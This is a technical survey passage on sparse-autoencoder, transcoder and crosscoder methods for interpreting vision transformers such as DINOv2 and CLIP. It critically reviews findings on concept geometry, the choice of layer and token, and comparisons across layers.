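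The dictionary also contained pairs of atoms that point in almost exactly opposite directions. In one pair, one atom responds to vertical lines and the other to horizontal lines. In another, one responds to white shirts and the other to black shirts. An SAE with nonnegative codes needs two atoms to represent both ends of a scale, whereas PCA could use one atom with positive and negative codes. Opposite pairs violate the condition that atoms be nearly perpendicular, but they are compatible with a linear representation in which some features can be positive or negative.

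Concepts that often occur together have only a weak tendency to point in similar directions. Fel and colleagues compared ZᵀZ, which measures how strongly each pair of concepts is active together, with DDᵀ, which contains the inner products of the atoms. The correlation was r = 0.28, so one matrix accounts for about 8 percent of the variance in the other.

Even this weak correlation may partly follow from the method. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the products gives

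tr(ZᵀZDDᵀ) = ‖ZD‖²

which is the squared length of the reconstruction and is always positive. Fel and colleagues point out that linear reconstruction may therefore produce a positive relation by itself. They also found no clear groups in the pattern of co-activation. A few concepts for position were active across the entire dataset, which does not fit the assumption of sparsity.

These results describe the dictionary, and the archetypal constraint may have produced some of them. The earlier comparison of methods on DINOv2 gives a reason to suspect this. Stable rank is the total squared length of the atoms divided by the share of it that lies along their most common direction:

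Stable rank = ‖D‖²_F / ‖D‖²_2

The stable rank of a dictionary is 1 if all atoms are parallel and 768 if they spread evenly over the 768 dimensions. It was 141.6 for the TopK SAE and 5.9 for the relaxed archetypal SAE, although both captured about 89 percent of the variance, so dictionaries that fit the same backbone about equally well can have very different geometries.

Fel and colleagues describe the dictionary as becoming more coherent than its random starting point. But the atoms are averages of centroids, so even random weights would not spread their directions evenly. Repeating the analysis with an ordinary SAE on the same tokens would help separate the geometry of DINOv2 from the effect of this averaging constraint.

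### Tokens as sums of mixtures

Fel and colleagues also examined the tokens without a dictionary. Within one image, a few principal components explained most of the variation between patch tokens. When displayed as colors, these components changed smoothly within objects and often shifted at their outlines. The pattern remained after the researchers removed the directions that encode position.

To explain such smooth variation, they propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It replaces unlimited directions with landmarks, called archetypes, and divides the landmarks into groups, called tiles. One tile might contain animals, another colors and another positions. Each active tile contributes a weighted average of its landmarks, and the token is the sum of these contributions. In symbols,

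x = Σ_{i∈S} z_i A_i

where the rows of A_i are the landmarks of tile i, the entries of z_i are nonnegative and sum to one, and S is a small set of active tiles.

For example, a token on a rabbit's back might be

(0.9 rabbit + 0.1 fox) + (0.7 brown + 0.3 white)

Under this hypothesis, the code for "rabbit" cannot exceed 1, and raising it means lowering the share of another animal, whereas in an SAE the code can be any nonnegative number. The contributions of one tile fill a convex region with landmarks at its corners. The Minkowski sum of two regions consists of every sum of a point in one and a point in the other. For example, the sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment is a rectangle.

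The main theoretical argument starts from attention, where each head averages value vectors under positive weights that sum to one. If head h gives the value vector v_hi the weight α_hi and then applies a learned matrix W_h, the output of the block is

y = Σ_h Σ_i α_hi W_h v_hi

Each head's average lies in the convex hull of its value vectors. A linear map turns each hull into another convex region, so the block's output lies in the Minkowski sum of these regions, one per head.

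The derivation is correct for one attention block and one image, but the hypothesis needs landmarks that many images share. The value vectors are computed from the image itself, so their hulls change from one image to the next. The residual stream also contains the token's earlier vector and the outputs of the MLP blocks, whose nonlinear functions the derivation does not cover. The derivation therefore shows that attention can produce this geometry, but not that a layer's activations have it.

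DINOv2's training gives some reason to expect shared landmarks. Its image and patch losses each use probabilities over a separate set of 128,000 learned prototypes. Fel and colleagues suggest that this encourages tokens to become mixtures of prototypes. They also cite Peter Gärdenfors's proposal from cognitive science that concepts are convex regions of a space with dimensions such as color and weight.

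They report three kinds of experimental evidence, all from the last layer:

- Straight lines between two tokens soon moved away from the other tokens. Paths that moved through neighboring tokens stayed close to the data.
- Archetypal analysis with about ten landmarks per image reconstructed the tokens at least as well as the SAE.
- After the researchers sorted the landmarks by cluster, the landmarks formed groups that tended to be active together.

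The result on paths only weakly supports the hypothesis. A path through neighboring tokens stays near the data almost by construction, whatever shape the data has. A Minkowski sum of convex regions is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The finding that straight lines leave the data therefore fits the hypothesis only if tokens use different sets of tiles or fill only part of the available region.

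The reconstruction result shows that the tokens of one image occupy a small region. But the comparison is uneven, because archetypal analysis fits new landmarks to each image while the SAE uses one dictionary for all images. The comparison also uses a single tile, so it does not test whether tokens are sums of several mixtures. The groups of landmarks are more direct evidence on that question, although clustering can make a matrix look more orderly than it is.

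Fel and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and note that other geometries could produce the same patterns. A stronger test would fit one set of landmarks to many images and compare its error on new images to that of an SAE that has the same number of atoms and active codes.

### Consequences for cosine similarity and steering

If concepts are landmarks, cosine similarity can be misleading. The points (1, 1) and (2, 2) have a cosine similarity of 1 but are in different places. Moving the origin can also change the cosine similarity between two points without changing the distance between them. For (3, 1) and (3, −1), moving the origin to (3, 0) changes the cosine similarity from 0.8 to −1.

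Opposite pairs cause difficulties under either hypothesis. "White shirt" and "black shirt" have a cosine near −1, so a search for similar concepts would rank them among the least similar, although both describe the color of a shirt. A researcher could use the absolute value of the cosine to group concepts by topic, but would need to keep the sign to find concepts with the same meaning.

The hypothesis also changes how a researcher would steer a model, which means editing its activations to strengthen or weaken a concept. The usual method adds a multiple of an atom, a + s·D_i, and a larger s is supposed to give more of the concept. If the concept is a landmark, the edit should instead replace part of the current mixture. Let m be the token's contribution from one tile and ℓ the desired landmark. The edited activation is

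a′ = a + t(ℓ − m), with t between 0 and 1

At t = 1, the tile contributes only the landmark, and increasing t further would move the activation outside the normal region. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why steering often stops working, or reverses, when the edit is too strong. This explanation is not specific to their hypothesis, because a linear concept with a limited range of natural strengths would also produce abnormal activations if pushed too far.

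Landmark steering requires knowing m, which the activation a does not determine. The same region can be written as a Minkowski sum in several ways. A regular hexagon, for example, is both the sum of three line segments and the sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions. Even with unlimited activations from one layer, we could not tell which decomposition matches the network's computation. Fel and colleagues therefore propose using the attention weights and the activations of earlier layers, which contain information about the separate contributions before the network adds them.

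## How the choice of layer and token changes the concepts

Before fitting a dictionary, a researcher has to decide which vectors go into the matrix A. This means choosing a point in the network, a layer, a set of tokens and a way to scale the vectors. DINOv2's base model with registers has 261 tokens at each of 12 layers, so two studies of the same checkpoint can analyze quite different vectors.

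### Residual stream or block output

The residual stream contains everything that earlier blocks have added to a token, while a block's output contains only what that block adds. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector stands for "fur" and the second for "dog". A token enters an MLP block as (4, 0) and the block adds (0, 1), so the token becomes (4, 1) in the residual stream. An SAE that ignores "dog" still captures 16/17, or 94 percent, of the squared length there, but it captures none of the block's output, which is only (0, 1).

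Block outputs are therefore suited to studying what one layer computes, and the residual stream to studying what information is available to later layers. Patterns that enter the residual stream early, such as position, can appear in the dictionaries of many layers.

Studies do not always make clear whether they used the residual stream or the MLP output. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) describe training SAEs on the residual stream of a base-size CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, but the evaluation table for their ReLU SAEs lists the MLP output as the site. The losses support the table. Replacing the first layer's activations with zeros raised the model's loss from 3.41 to 4.34. If the loss covers ImageNet's 1,000 classes, setting the whole residual stream to zero would have erased the image and raised the loss to at least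 6.91, the value for uniform guessing. The researchers therefore probably zeroed only the MLP output.

### Sparsity in CLIP

In these SAEs, Joseph and colleagues found that patch tokens typically had 300 to 700 active latents. The [CLS] token had far fewer in early layers and changed from a sparse to a dense code around layers 6 and 7, counting from 0. Their results for the first six layers show how much these numbers depend on the L1 penalty λ:

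| Layer, from 0 | Mean L0, λ = 0.0001 | [CLS] L0, λ = 0.0001 | Mean L0, λ = 0.00001 | [CLS] L0, λ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 3.4 | 598 | 36 |
| 1 | 250 | 3.7 | 1,479 | 89 |
| 2 | 294 | 12 | 1,939 | 365 |
| 3 | 417 | 7.3 | 1,978 | 629 |
| 4 | 406 | 16 | 1,975 | 1,114 |
| 5 | 368 | 31 | 1,841 | 1,285 |

With the stronger penalty, the SAEs captured 77 to 89 percent of the variance. With the weaker one, they captured at least 98 percent. The [CLS] code then already had more than 1,000 active latents at layer 4, so the layer at which [CLS] becomes dense depends partly on the penalty. The gap between [CLS] and the patch tokens is more robust because it appears at every layer in the table under both penalties.

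The early [CLS] token may contain more patterns than its low L0 suggests. At layer 0, the [CLS] vector is short and some patch vectors are very long. An L1 penalty sets weak components to zero, so a short vector gets fewer active latents than a long one with the same mix of patterns. The SAE also trains on 49 patch tokens for every [CLS] token, so its atoms mostly fit patches.

Joseph and colleagues avoided the second problem in the Prisma toolkit by training a separate SAE for each kind of token. The share of latents that were ever active rose with depth for [CLS] and fell for patch tokens. They suggest that information moves from the patches to [CLS], and that the best K for a TopK SAE therefore depends on both the layer and the kind of token. But the share for patch tokens could also fall because these tokens become more alike, so these results alone do not show that information moves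 to [CLS].

Central patches also had a higher L0 than outer ones, and this difference persisted through the last layer. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, a release of eight SAEs for different layers of a large CLIP model, shows a similar pattern in reconstruction error, with outer patch tokens easier to reconstruct than central ones. Each SAE has 65,536 latents and uses TopK with K = 32, which fixes L0, so differences in complexity between patches appear in the error instead. The researchers trained each SAE on 1.2 billion tokens from 4.5 million images, using all 257 tokens per image (256 patch tokens and [CLS]).

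This is probably because photographs usually have their main subject near the center. However, the outer tokens would also have smaller squared errors if their vectors were shorter. The researchers describe all their findings as preliminary.

### Early, middle and late layers

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on the [CLS] token at each layer of a 40-layer DINOv2 model. They found that the latents were hardly active in early layers and concluded that the early [CLS] token carries no information. This is plausible because [CLS] starts as the same vector for every image, and the SAE's bias can reproduce a constant vector without any active latents.

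But their only evidence is the SAE's own measurements, and an L1 penalty removes weak components even if they differ reliably between images. The result therefore shows that early [CLS] vectors vary little, but not that they carry no information. Training a linear classifier on them would test more directly whether they do.

In later layers, Olson and colleagues tested whether latents correspond to groups of classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. For each latent, they found the smallest WordNet category that includes every ImageNet class on which the latent is active. The latent's ontological coverage is

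Coverage = (number of classes on which the latent is active) / (number of ImageNet classes in that category)

A latent that is active on four of the five classes in a category has a coverage of 0.8. A latent for a single class always scores 1, so coverage is more informative for latents that are active on several classes. At layer 24, most latents were active either on one class or on many unrelated ones. Layer 36 had 90 latents that exactly matched a category of several classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships. Across all 40 layers, 479 of 491,520 latents had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the 61,440 neurons.

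Late layers are therefore a reasonable choice for finding broad categories in [CLS], although the last layer is not always best. In the CLIP suite, layer 20 appeared to have the most interpretable latents on an automated test, ahead of the more commonly used layer 22. For CLIP's patch tokens, the penultimate layer is safer than the last, because the loss does not depend on the last layer's patch outputs.

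### [CLS], patch, register or pooled tokens

Patch tokens provide a map of where concepts appear in an image, while the [CLS] token and pooled activations, usually the average of the patch tokens, each provide only one vector per image. If a dictionary reconstructs every patch token, the average of the patch codes reconstructs the pooled vector. A concept with a strength of 5 on only one of 256 patches then has a pooled strength of about 0.02. If each patch has eight concepts, the average can contain up to 2,048. An SAE that allows only a few active latents per pooled vector has to use atoms for whole scenes or common combinations, and may miss small objects.

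All tokens have the same width, and *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that most vision transformers process [CLS] and patch tokens with identical operators. A direction may still have different meanings in the two. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) argues that their feature spaces may not align if a large model draws its global information from registers instead of patches. Applying a [CLS] dictionary to the patch tokens to locate a concept could then produce a misleading map or none at all.

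### Footprint entropy

Fel and colleagues included all 261 tokens when they extracted 32,000 concepts from DINOv2, so they could check which tokens each concept uses. A concept's footprint is its average code at each token position over many images. If ω_j is this average at position j, the share of the footprint at that position and the footprint entropy are

p_j = ω_j / Σ_l ω_l

H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

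The entropy is 0 for a concept active at only one position, 1.39 for one spread equally over the four registers, 4.85 for one spread equally over the left half of the patch grid, and 5.56 for one spread equally over all tokens.

Footprint entropy measures how much a concept depends on the token's position, not how large an area the concept covers. A concept for rabbit ears may be active on three patches per image, but ears can appear almost anywhere in the frame, so the concept's average over 1.4 million images is nearly uniform and its entropy is high.

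Most concepts had high entropy. The low-entropy concepts included some active only near one side of the image, one active only on [CLS], and hundreds active only on registers.

The [CLS]-only concept is active in every image, so it is unlikely to carry much information about any particular one. Fel and colleagues relate it to the token's position embedding and compare it to an ID or passport. [CLS] may still contain a lot of information through the other concepts in its code, which do not count as exclusive because they also occur on patches or registers.

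The register-only concepts respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur, light reflected through water, lens distortion and artistic style. Fel and colleagues find it striking that registers have hundreds of exclusive concepts and [CLS] only one. Registers make up 1.5 percent of the tokens, and a proportional share of the dictionary would be about 490 concepts. The proportional share for [CLS] would be about 120, so by this rough standard its single exclusive concept is more surprising than the registers' hundreds.

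Codes are also stronger on average on registers and [CLS] than on patches. Strong activations contribute more to the squared error, which may be why the SAE has more atoms for registers. The descriptions of these concepts come from looking at the images that activate them. Adding motion blur to ordinary photographs and measuring the change in the codes would directly test one of these descriptions.

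### Concepts for position

Three other concepts are fairly weakly active throughout the dataset. They indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. A token in the lower left corner might therefore use two of its roughly eight active concepts for position.

Fel and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict a token's place in the grid from its activation at different layers. The predictions were almost perfect up to layer 8 and much less accurate afterward. The directions that encode position also shrank from many dimensions to about two, as if the network had replaced a list of places with a horizontal and a vertical coordinate. The three concepts are consistent with this, since "left" and "right" cover the horizontal coordinate and a weak code for "bottom" can indicate the top.

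Extracting concepts from a middle layer would probably yield more position concepts, and more precise ones. A researcher who wants only visual content can subtract the average activation at each position before fitting the dictionary. This removes constant differences between positions, but it can also remove real patterns in photographs, such as sky at the top.

### What a patch token describes

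Attention can put information about one part of an image into the token for another. Suppose each token has two coordinates, the first for "grass" and the second for "dog". A token on a patch of grass starts as (1, 0). One attention head gives half its weight to a dog patch with the value vector (0, 1), and the other half to tokens whose value vectors are zero. If the block adds the resulting average, (0, 0.5), to the grass token unchanged, the token becomes (1, 0.5). A dictionary with atoms along the two axes gives "dog" a code of 0.5 on this patch, so the concept map for "dog" highlights a patch that contains only grass.

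The residual connection works against this mixing because it carries the token's earlier vector forward. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found that in models trained with a [CLS] token, patch tokens away from the image's edge still resembled their own patch most closely in higher layers. Classifiers trained on single patch tokens from those layers did poorly, presumably because the tokens remained local. Such classifiers did well in models that classify from the average of all patch tokens, which suggests that each token in those models contained information about the whole image.

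*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also reports that patch tokens keep their spatial information through most of the network, but found strong mixing in the last layer. A single patch token from that layer was enough to classify 75.75 percent of validation images correctly on average, and 80.16 percent for the best patch position. The two studies disagree about how local the final patch tokens are in a [CLS]-trained model. Differences in training might explain this, so testing the backbone being used is safer than relying on either result.

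DINOv2 has an extreme case, which Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere" concepts. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important concepts is active around the animal but not on it. When they masked parts of the image, they found that the concept depends mainly on the animal. Their classifier uses the average of the patch tokens together with [CLS], so background tokens can contribute evidence for the class.

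Someone who saw only the concept map could conclude that the model relies on the background. A researcher has to change the picture to find out which part of it causes the concept.

### Scaling each token

Stevens and colleagues scale every token to length one. This keeps long tokens from dominating the squared error, but it also discards any information in their length, so (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) become identical. Recording activations after a layer normalization has a similar effect, but the learned weights in that step also stretch some coordinates more than others.

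When A contains several kinds of token, the mean over all tokens is almost the same as the mean of the patch tokens. Subtracting it leaves every [CLS] vector with the constant difference between an average [CLS] token and an average patch, and the dictionary needs an atom to represent that difference. Subtracting a separate mean for each kind of token would probably remove the [CLS]-only concept that Fel and colleagues found. The number of concepts specific to one kind of token can therefore depend on preprocessing as well as on the backbone.

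### What a study needs to report

To make its concepts comparable with those of another study, a study needs to state:

- the exact checkpoint, the input resolution and the images that supplied the activations
- the layer, how the study numbers layers, and whether the vectors come from the residual stream or a block's output
- which tokens A includes, and how many of each kind
- any centering or scaling, and which tokens determined the mean
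- the extraction method, the size of the dictionary and the sparsity setting
- R² and L0 for each kind of token

Layer numbers alone can cause confusion. Joseph and colleagues count from 0, so "layer 11" is the last layer in their work, but it is the second to last in PatchSAE.

An average over all tokens can hide poor reconstruction of one kind of token. For example, if every token has the same variance and an SAE captures 90 percent of it on 256 patch tokens but only 20 percent on [CLS], the overall R² is 0.897. It would be 0.9 if the SAE also captured 90 percent on [CLS].

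## Comparing concepts across layers

Researchers can study what changes between the layers of a vision transformer by comparing two layers as wholes or by comparing the concepts they extract from each.

### One number for two layers

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two layers treat the same inputs as similar. Let X and Y hold the activations of the two layers for the same n inputs, with one row per input and the mean subtracted from each column. The most common version is

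CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

CKA also equals the cosine similarity between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the tables of inner products between all pairs of inputs in each layer. It is 1 if the tables are identical up to scale and 0 if no column of X correlates with any column of Y. The layers can have different widths, so CKA can also compare layers from different networks.

CKA does not measure whether two layers store a concept in the same direction. Rotating all of a layer's vectors leaves their inner products unchanged, so the CKA between the original and rotated vectors is 1 even if every concept now points in a different direction. CKA also gives little weight to concepts with low variance. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates, grass with a variance of 9 and stripes with a variance of 1. If a later layer keeps grass but loses stripes, CKA is still 81/(9√82) ≈ 0.99.

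*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu et al., 2021) used CKA to compare every pair of layers in vision transformers and in ResNets. The transformers' early and late layers were fairly similar, while the ResNets' layers fell into distinct stages. Roughly the lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled the lowest quarter of a transformer's. Residual connections explained part of the similarity between transformer layers, because removing the connection around one block made the layers before it dissimilar to those after it. These results show that much of a transformer's activation pattern persists from layer to layer, but they don't identify which concepts persist.

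### What appears at each depth

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* compares concepts across layers by training a TopK SAE on the residual stream at each layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, using all tokens. For each layer, the researchers chose a dictionary size and a K that left less than 15 percent of the activations' squared length unexplained. Deeper layers generally needed a larger dictionary or more active latents, except for the last two layers, which needed fewer.

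The team labeled 6,600 latents by hand, 200 per layer. This corresponds to 11 layers per model rather than 12, and the layer numbers in the published examples run from 0 to 10. For each latent, the annotators saw the images, patches and classes that activated it most. The patches are most useful in early layers, where a latent may be active on a single patch and the full image gives little clue to what it detects. The annotators sorted the latents into categories such as line, shape, color, texture, object, background and position, with separate categories for latents that mixed several patterns or had no visible pattern.

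In the supervised ViT, one latent at layer 0 detects L-shaped corners, but only when the corner falls entirely within one patch. The second layer has latents for curves, and tests with synthetic curves showed that each responds to a particular angle and that together they cover all angles. At layer 5, one latent responds to the foreheads of many different animals. Some early latents respond to a fixed row, column or patch, whatever the image shows, and deeper latents of this kind cover broader areas.

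To test whether people could interpret the latents, the team mixed them with single neurons and rated each one without knowing which it was. Sixteen students from outside the field did the same. Both groups rated latents as more interpretable than neurons at every layer. Ratings were lower in the middle layers, where some latents respond to things that are hard to name, such as the gap between two objects or a vanishing point. Annotators could see the most activating classes, which may have made them more likely to label latents in late layers as objects, so the exact proportions of each category are less reliable than the broad trend.

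Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) report a similar trend in the large CLIP model. For *VisualScratchpad*, a tool for inspecting the concepts that vision-language models use, they trained SAEs on six of the model's 24 layers and found colors and simple textures in the early layers, objects in the middle and whole scenes in the late ones. They give examples but do not count the latents of each kind in each layer. Objects seem to appear relatively earlier in this model than in the base-size models, where they become common in the late layers. However, the hand-labeled study had no category for scenes, so part of the difference may come from the labels.

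### Similarity, persistence and causation

Finding colors in earlier layers and objects in later ones does not show how individual concepts are related. Suppose SAEs find a concept for green surfaces at layer 3, another at layer 4, and one for Granny Smith apples at layer 9. Three different claims might be true, and each needs its own evidence: the two green concepts may point in similar directions, the one at layer 4 may be the same signal already present at layer 3, and green may help produce the apple concept.

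To measure how similar the concepts in two layers are, a researcher can pair the layers' atoms, for instance with the Hungarian algorithm, and compute the cosine between the atoms in each pair. These cosines are meaningful within one network because all layers add to the same residual stream and share its coordinates. They still need a baseline, since two TopK SAEs trained on the same DINOv2 activations had a mean cosine of only 0.54. If SAEs from layers 3 and 4 also scored 0.54, that would not be evidence that the layers differ. Similar atoms may also be active on different tokens, so the cosine alone does not show that a particular signal was carried forward.

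Persistence requires following one token through the blocks. Let d be the concept's direction, a_i and a_j the token's activations at an earlier and a later layer, and o_b the output of block b between them. Because each block adds its output to the residual stream,

⟨a_j, d⟩ = ⟨a_i, d⟩ + Σ_b ⟨o_b, d⟩

The researcher has to measure each block's contribution separately to tell whether a concept persisted between two layers or was erased and rewritten. Suppose the reading along the concept direction d is 4 at both layers. If every block between them contributes about zero, the concept persisted. If one block contributes −4 and a later one +4, the network erased the concept and wrote it again.

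To show causation, the researcher changes the early concept, reruns the blocks in between and measures the later concept's code. Changes of the same size to other concepts active on the same token provide a control. But the residual stream also carries the change directly to the later layer. If the change is Δ and the later latent has encoder column w, the latent's pre-activation moves by ⟨Δ, w⟩ even if no block responds to the change. This direct effect is causal, but it shows only that Δ and w overlap. Subtracting it from the total change in pre-activation leaves the part the blocks computed from the early concept.

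### Links in the residual replacement model

The residual replacement model represents a network as a graph. Each node is an SAE latent at one layer, and each edge connects latents in neighboring layers. For a given image, the importance of the edge from an early latent u to a later latent v is approximately

I(u → v) = (∂m/∂v) · (∂v/∂u) · (u − u′)

where m is the score of the class being explained minus the mean score over all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u over the dataset. Suppose a "green" latent is 3 above its median, each unit of it raises an "apple" latent by 0.5, and each unit of "apple" raises the class score by 2. The importance of the edge is then 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3.

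The method finds a circuit, a small subgraph that accounts for a prediction, by first selecting the most important latents in the last layer. It then works backward, adding the latents with the strongest edges to those already selected. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the method adjusts how they pass through attention and normalization. It averages each latent over all tokens, which makes the graph small enough to read but discards where in the image each concept occurs.

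The team tested how well circuits reproduce the original model on 1,500 ImageNet images. If m(C) is the class score when only the circuit C remains active, the faithfulness of the circuit is

Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where G is the full graph and ∅ is the empty one. The causality score measures a different property. It is the average relative drop in the circuit's later latents after the researchers remove its latents from an earlier layer. Both scores below, in percent, are averages over many circuit sizes:

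| Backbone | Faithfulness | Faithfulness, neurons instead of latents | Faithfulness, random latents | Causality | Causality, random latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | 94.1 | 61.4 | 30.2 | 54.5 | 35.6 |
| DINOv2 | 85.1 | 42.8 | 27.5 | 54.8 | 33.9 |
| CLIP | 82.3 | 32.4 | 27.0 | 53.8 | 31.1 |

Circuits of latents therefore account for the class score much better than circuits of neurons. However, the 94.1 percent does not describe any single small circuit. The graph also includes the SAEs' reconstruction errors as nodes, and these have no interpretation. In one published circuit, such an error node helps produce a latent for the left side of objects.

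A third test removed the circuit and measured how much of the class score was lost. The circuits scored above 99 percent, but random sets of latents also scored between 78 and 90 percent, so this test separates good circuits from bad ones less clearly.

An older method, which ranks units by their effect on later layers, had slightly higher causality on the supervised ViT (57.2 percent), but its faithfulness was only 56.3 percent. So a concept can strongly affect later concepts without mattering much for the predicted class.

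One circuit explains why the supervised ViT recognizes a Granny Smith apple. Its latents represent green color up to layer 5, round shapes at layer 6, round fruits at layer 8 and Granny Smith apples specifically at layer 9. For every latent in the circuit, the most similar atom in the next layer also belonged to the circuit. In all but three pairs of neighboring layers, the strongest edges connected the most similar atoms. Many strong edges in this circuit therefore probably carry a concept forward instead of creating a new one, and the causality score counts both kinds of effect.

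Between layers 3 and 4, two earlier latents had similarly strong edges to one later latent, with cosines of 0.44 and 0.48. Their sum had a cosine of 0.62 with the later latent's atom, and the team suggests that the two combine to form it. But another layer 3 atom had a higher cosine with the same layer 4 atom, 0.68, so the cosines cannot establish which earlier concepts produce the later one. Removing the two latents separately and together would test this directly.

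To test the model's reliance on misleading cues, the team removed individual latents in seven ImageNet classes. For "freight car", they removed a latent for graffiti at layer 9. The class scores then better separated images of the real object from images that contain only the misleading cue. The average measure of this separation rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed (0.849 to 0.848). This is direct evidence that the predictions depend on these latents, but not that each edge leading to them is correct.

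### Transcoders and crosscoders

Separate SAEs leave researchers to work out the links between layers afterward. Other sparse networks learn a relation between activations as part of their training:

| Method | Reads | Reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | the residual stream at one layer | the same activation |
| Transcoder | the input of one MLP block | the output of that block |
| Crosscoder | the residual stream at several layers | the activation at each of these layers |
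| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | the inputs of all MLP blocks | the output of each block, from codes at the same and earlier layers |

Let x be the input of an MLP block and y its output. A transcoder computes z = ReLU(xW + c) and ŷ = zD + b, and its loss is

L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ_k z_k

An SAE on the MLP output can show that the block added the concept "dog" to a token. A transcoder latent also shows which input direction led to that addition, because the latent's column in W reads the MLP input and its atom in D writes to the output.

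A crosscoder computes one code from the activations a_ℓ of all the layers it covers and uses a separate dictionary for each layer:

z = ReLU(Σ_ℓ a_ℓ W_ℓ + c)

L = Σ_ℓ ‖a_ℓ − (zD_ℓ + b_ℓ)‖² + λ Σ_k z_k Σ_ℓ ‖D_ℓk‖

Here D_ℓk is the atom of latent k at layer ℓ. If the atom's lengths at four layers are 0, 1, 1 and 0.1, the concept appears at the second layer and is almost gone by the fourth. The atom's direction can also change between layers, so comparing separate SAEs by cosine similarity might make the same concept look like a new one.

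A shared code does not prove that a concept persists across layers. If a fur texture at layer 2 always occurs with a dog's body at layer 8, one latent can represent both. When its atom at each layer has length one, this latent incurs the same sparsity penalty as two separate latents would, but it leaves room in the dictionary for another concept. The code of an ordinary crosscoder also depends on later layers, so it cannot describe how the network computed an earlier layer's activations. Barez and colleagues describe a causal version that reads only from the current and earlier layers. Researchers can also train a crosscoder on several models at once to obtain a shared dictionary.

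### Cross-layer transcoders

A CLT combines the two ideas. At each layer i, it computes a sparse code z_i from the input of the MLP block. It predicts the output of the block at layer j from all the codes up to that layer:

ŷ_j = Σ_{i≤j} z_i D_{i→j}

Training minimizes the error at all layers together. In the version with JumpReLU, the loss is

L = Σ_j ‖y_j − ŷ_j‖² + λ Σ_i Σ_k tanh(s · z_ik · ‖D_ik‖)

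where s is a constant and ‖D_ik‖ is the combined length of all the atoms of latent k at layer i. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very strong code costs hardly more than a moderately strong one. This reduces the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

A concept that stays relevant over many layers needs only one latent, since it can contribute to every later block. The price is size. For L layers of width d and an expansion factor e, Barez and colleagues give the number of weights as

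ed²(L² + 3L)/2

A cross-layer transcoder with 12 layers, a width of 768 and an expansion factor of 16 has about 850 million weights, roughly ten times as many as the base-size vision transformer. Separate transcoders of the same width for each layer would need about 226 million.

Replacing the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) gives a simplified model whose parts are easier to inspect. It can match the original exactly on a single input only if the researcher keeps the original attention patterns and normalization and adds correction terms for the remaining errors. Barez and colleagues report that in an 18-layer language model, a full replacement without these measures agreed with the original's top prediction on only about half of the prompts.

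### Replacing CLIP's MLP blocks

In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) tested cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) as replacements for activations in two base-size CLIP models, one with 32-pixel patches and one with 16-pixel patches. They trained separate CLTs for each of the image datasets CIFAR-100, COCO and ImageNet-100, with an expansion factor of 16, and compared several sparsity rules. The CLTs usually captured about 89 to 95 percent of the variance of the MLP outputs. On CIFAR-100 with 32-pixel patches, the first and last layers were easiest to reconstruct, and R² fell to about 0.86 around layers 7 to 9.

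The researchers then ran CLIP with CLT outputs in place of MLP outputs, so that an error at one layer affected all later ones. They measured zero-shot accuracy, in which CLIP chooses the class name whose text vector best matches the image. These are the percentages for 32-pixel patches and a TopK rule with K = 128:

| Dataset | Original | CLT, [CLS] only, all layers | CLT, all tokens, last five layers | CLT, all tokens, all layers | Separate transcoders, all tokens, all layers |
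|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.74 | 62.08 | 51.12 | 53.89 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.36 | 43.10 | 39.12 | 39.54 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.86 | 80.44 | 68.90 | 70.10 |

Accuracy falls by 4 to 12 points when the replacement covers the patch tokens in early layers, and separate transcoders then do slightly better than the CLT. The drop depends on the model and the sparsity rule. With 16-pixel patches and JumpReLU, replacing everything lowered ImageNet-100 accuracy only from 84.34 to 83.12 percent.

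The success on [CLS] is weaker evidence than it seems, because in that test the patch tokens still pass through the original MLP blocks and attention copies their information to [CLS]. Replacing the [CLS] MLP outputs with their average would show how much the accuracy depends on those outputs.

Chatzoudis and colleagues also used the CLT to estimate how much each layer contributes to the MLP output at a later layer. If c_i = z_i D_{i→j} is the contribution of layer i to the reconstruction ŷ_j, its score is

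⟨c_i, ŷ_j⟩ / ‖ŷ_j‖²

The scores for one output sum to 1. For example, contributions of (1.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) to the reconstruction (2, 0) have scores of 0.75 and 0.25. Most of the contribution came from the layer itself for patch tokens, but it was spread over many earlier layers for [CLS].

They tested the scores by removing contributions from the last layer's reconstruction. On ImageNet-100, removing the layer with the highest score reduced accuracy from 80.54 to 74.94 percent, while keeping only the top four layers gave 80.56 percent. The pattern was less clear on CIFAR-100, where keeping the top four layers gave 59.96 percent, almost the same as removing the top one (59.68), and on COCO, where neither change had much effect.

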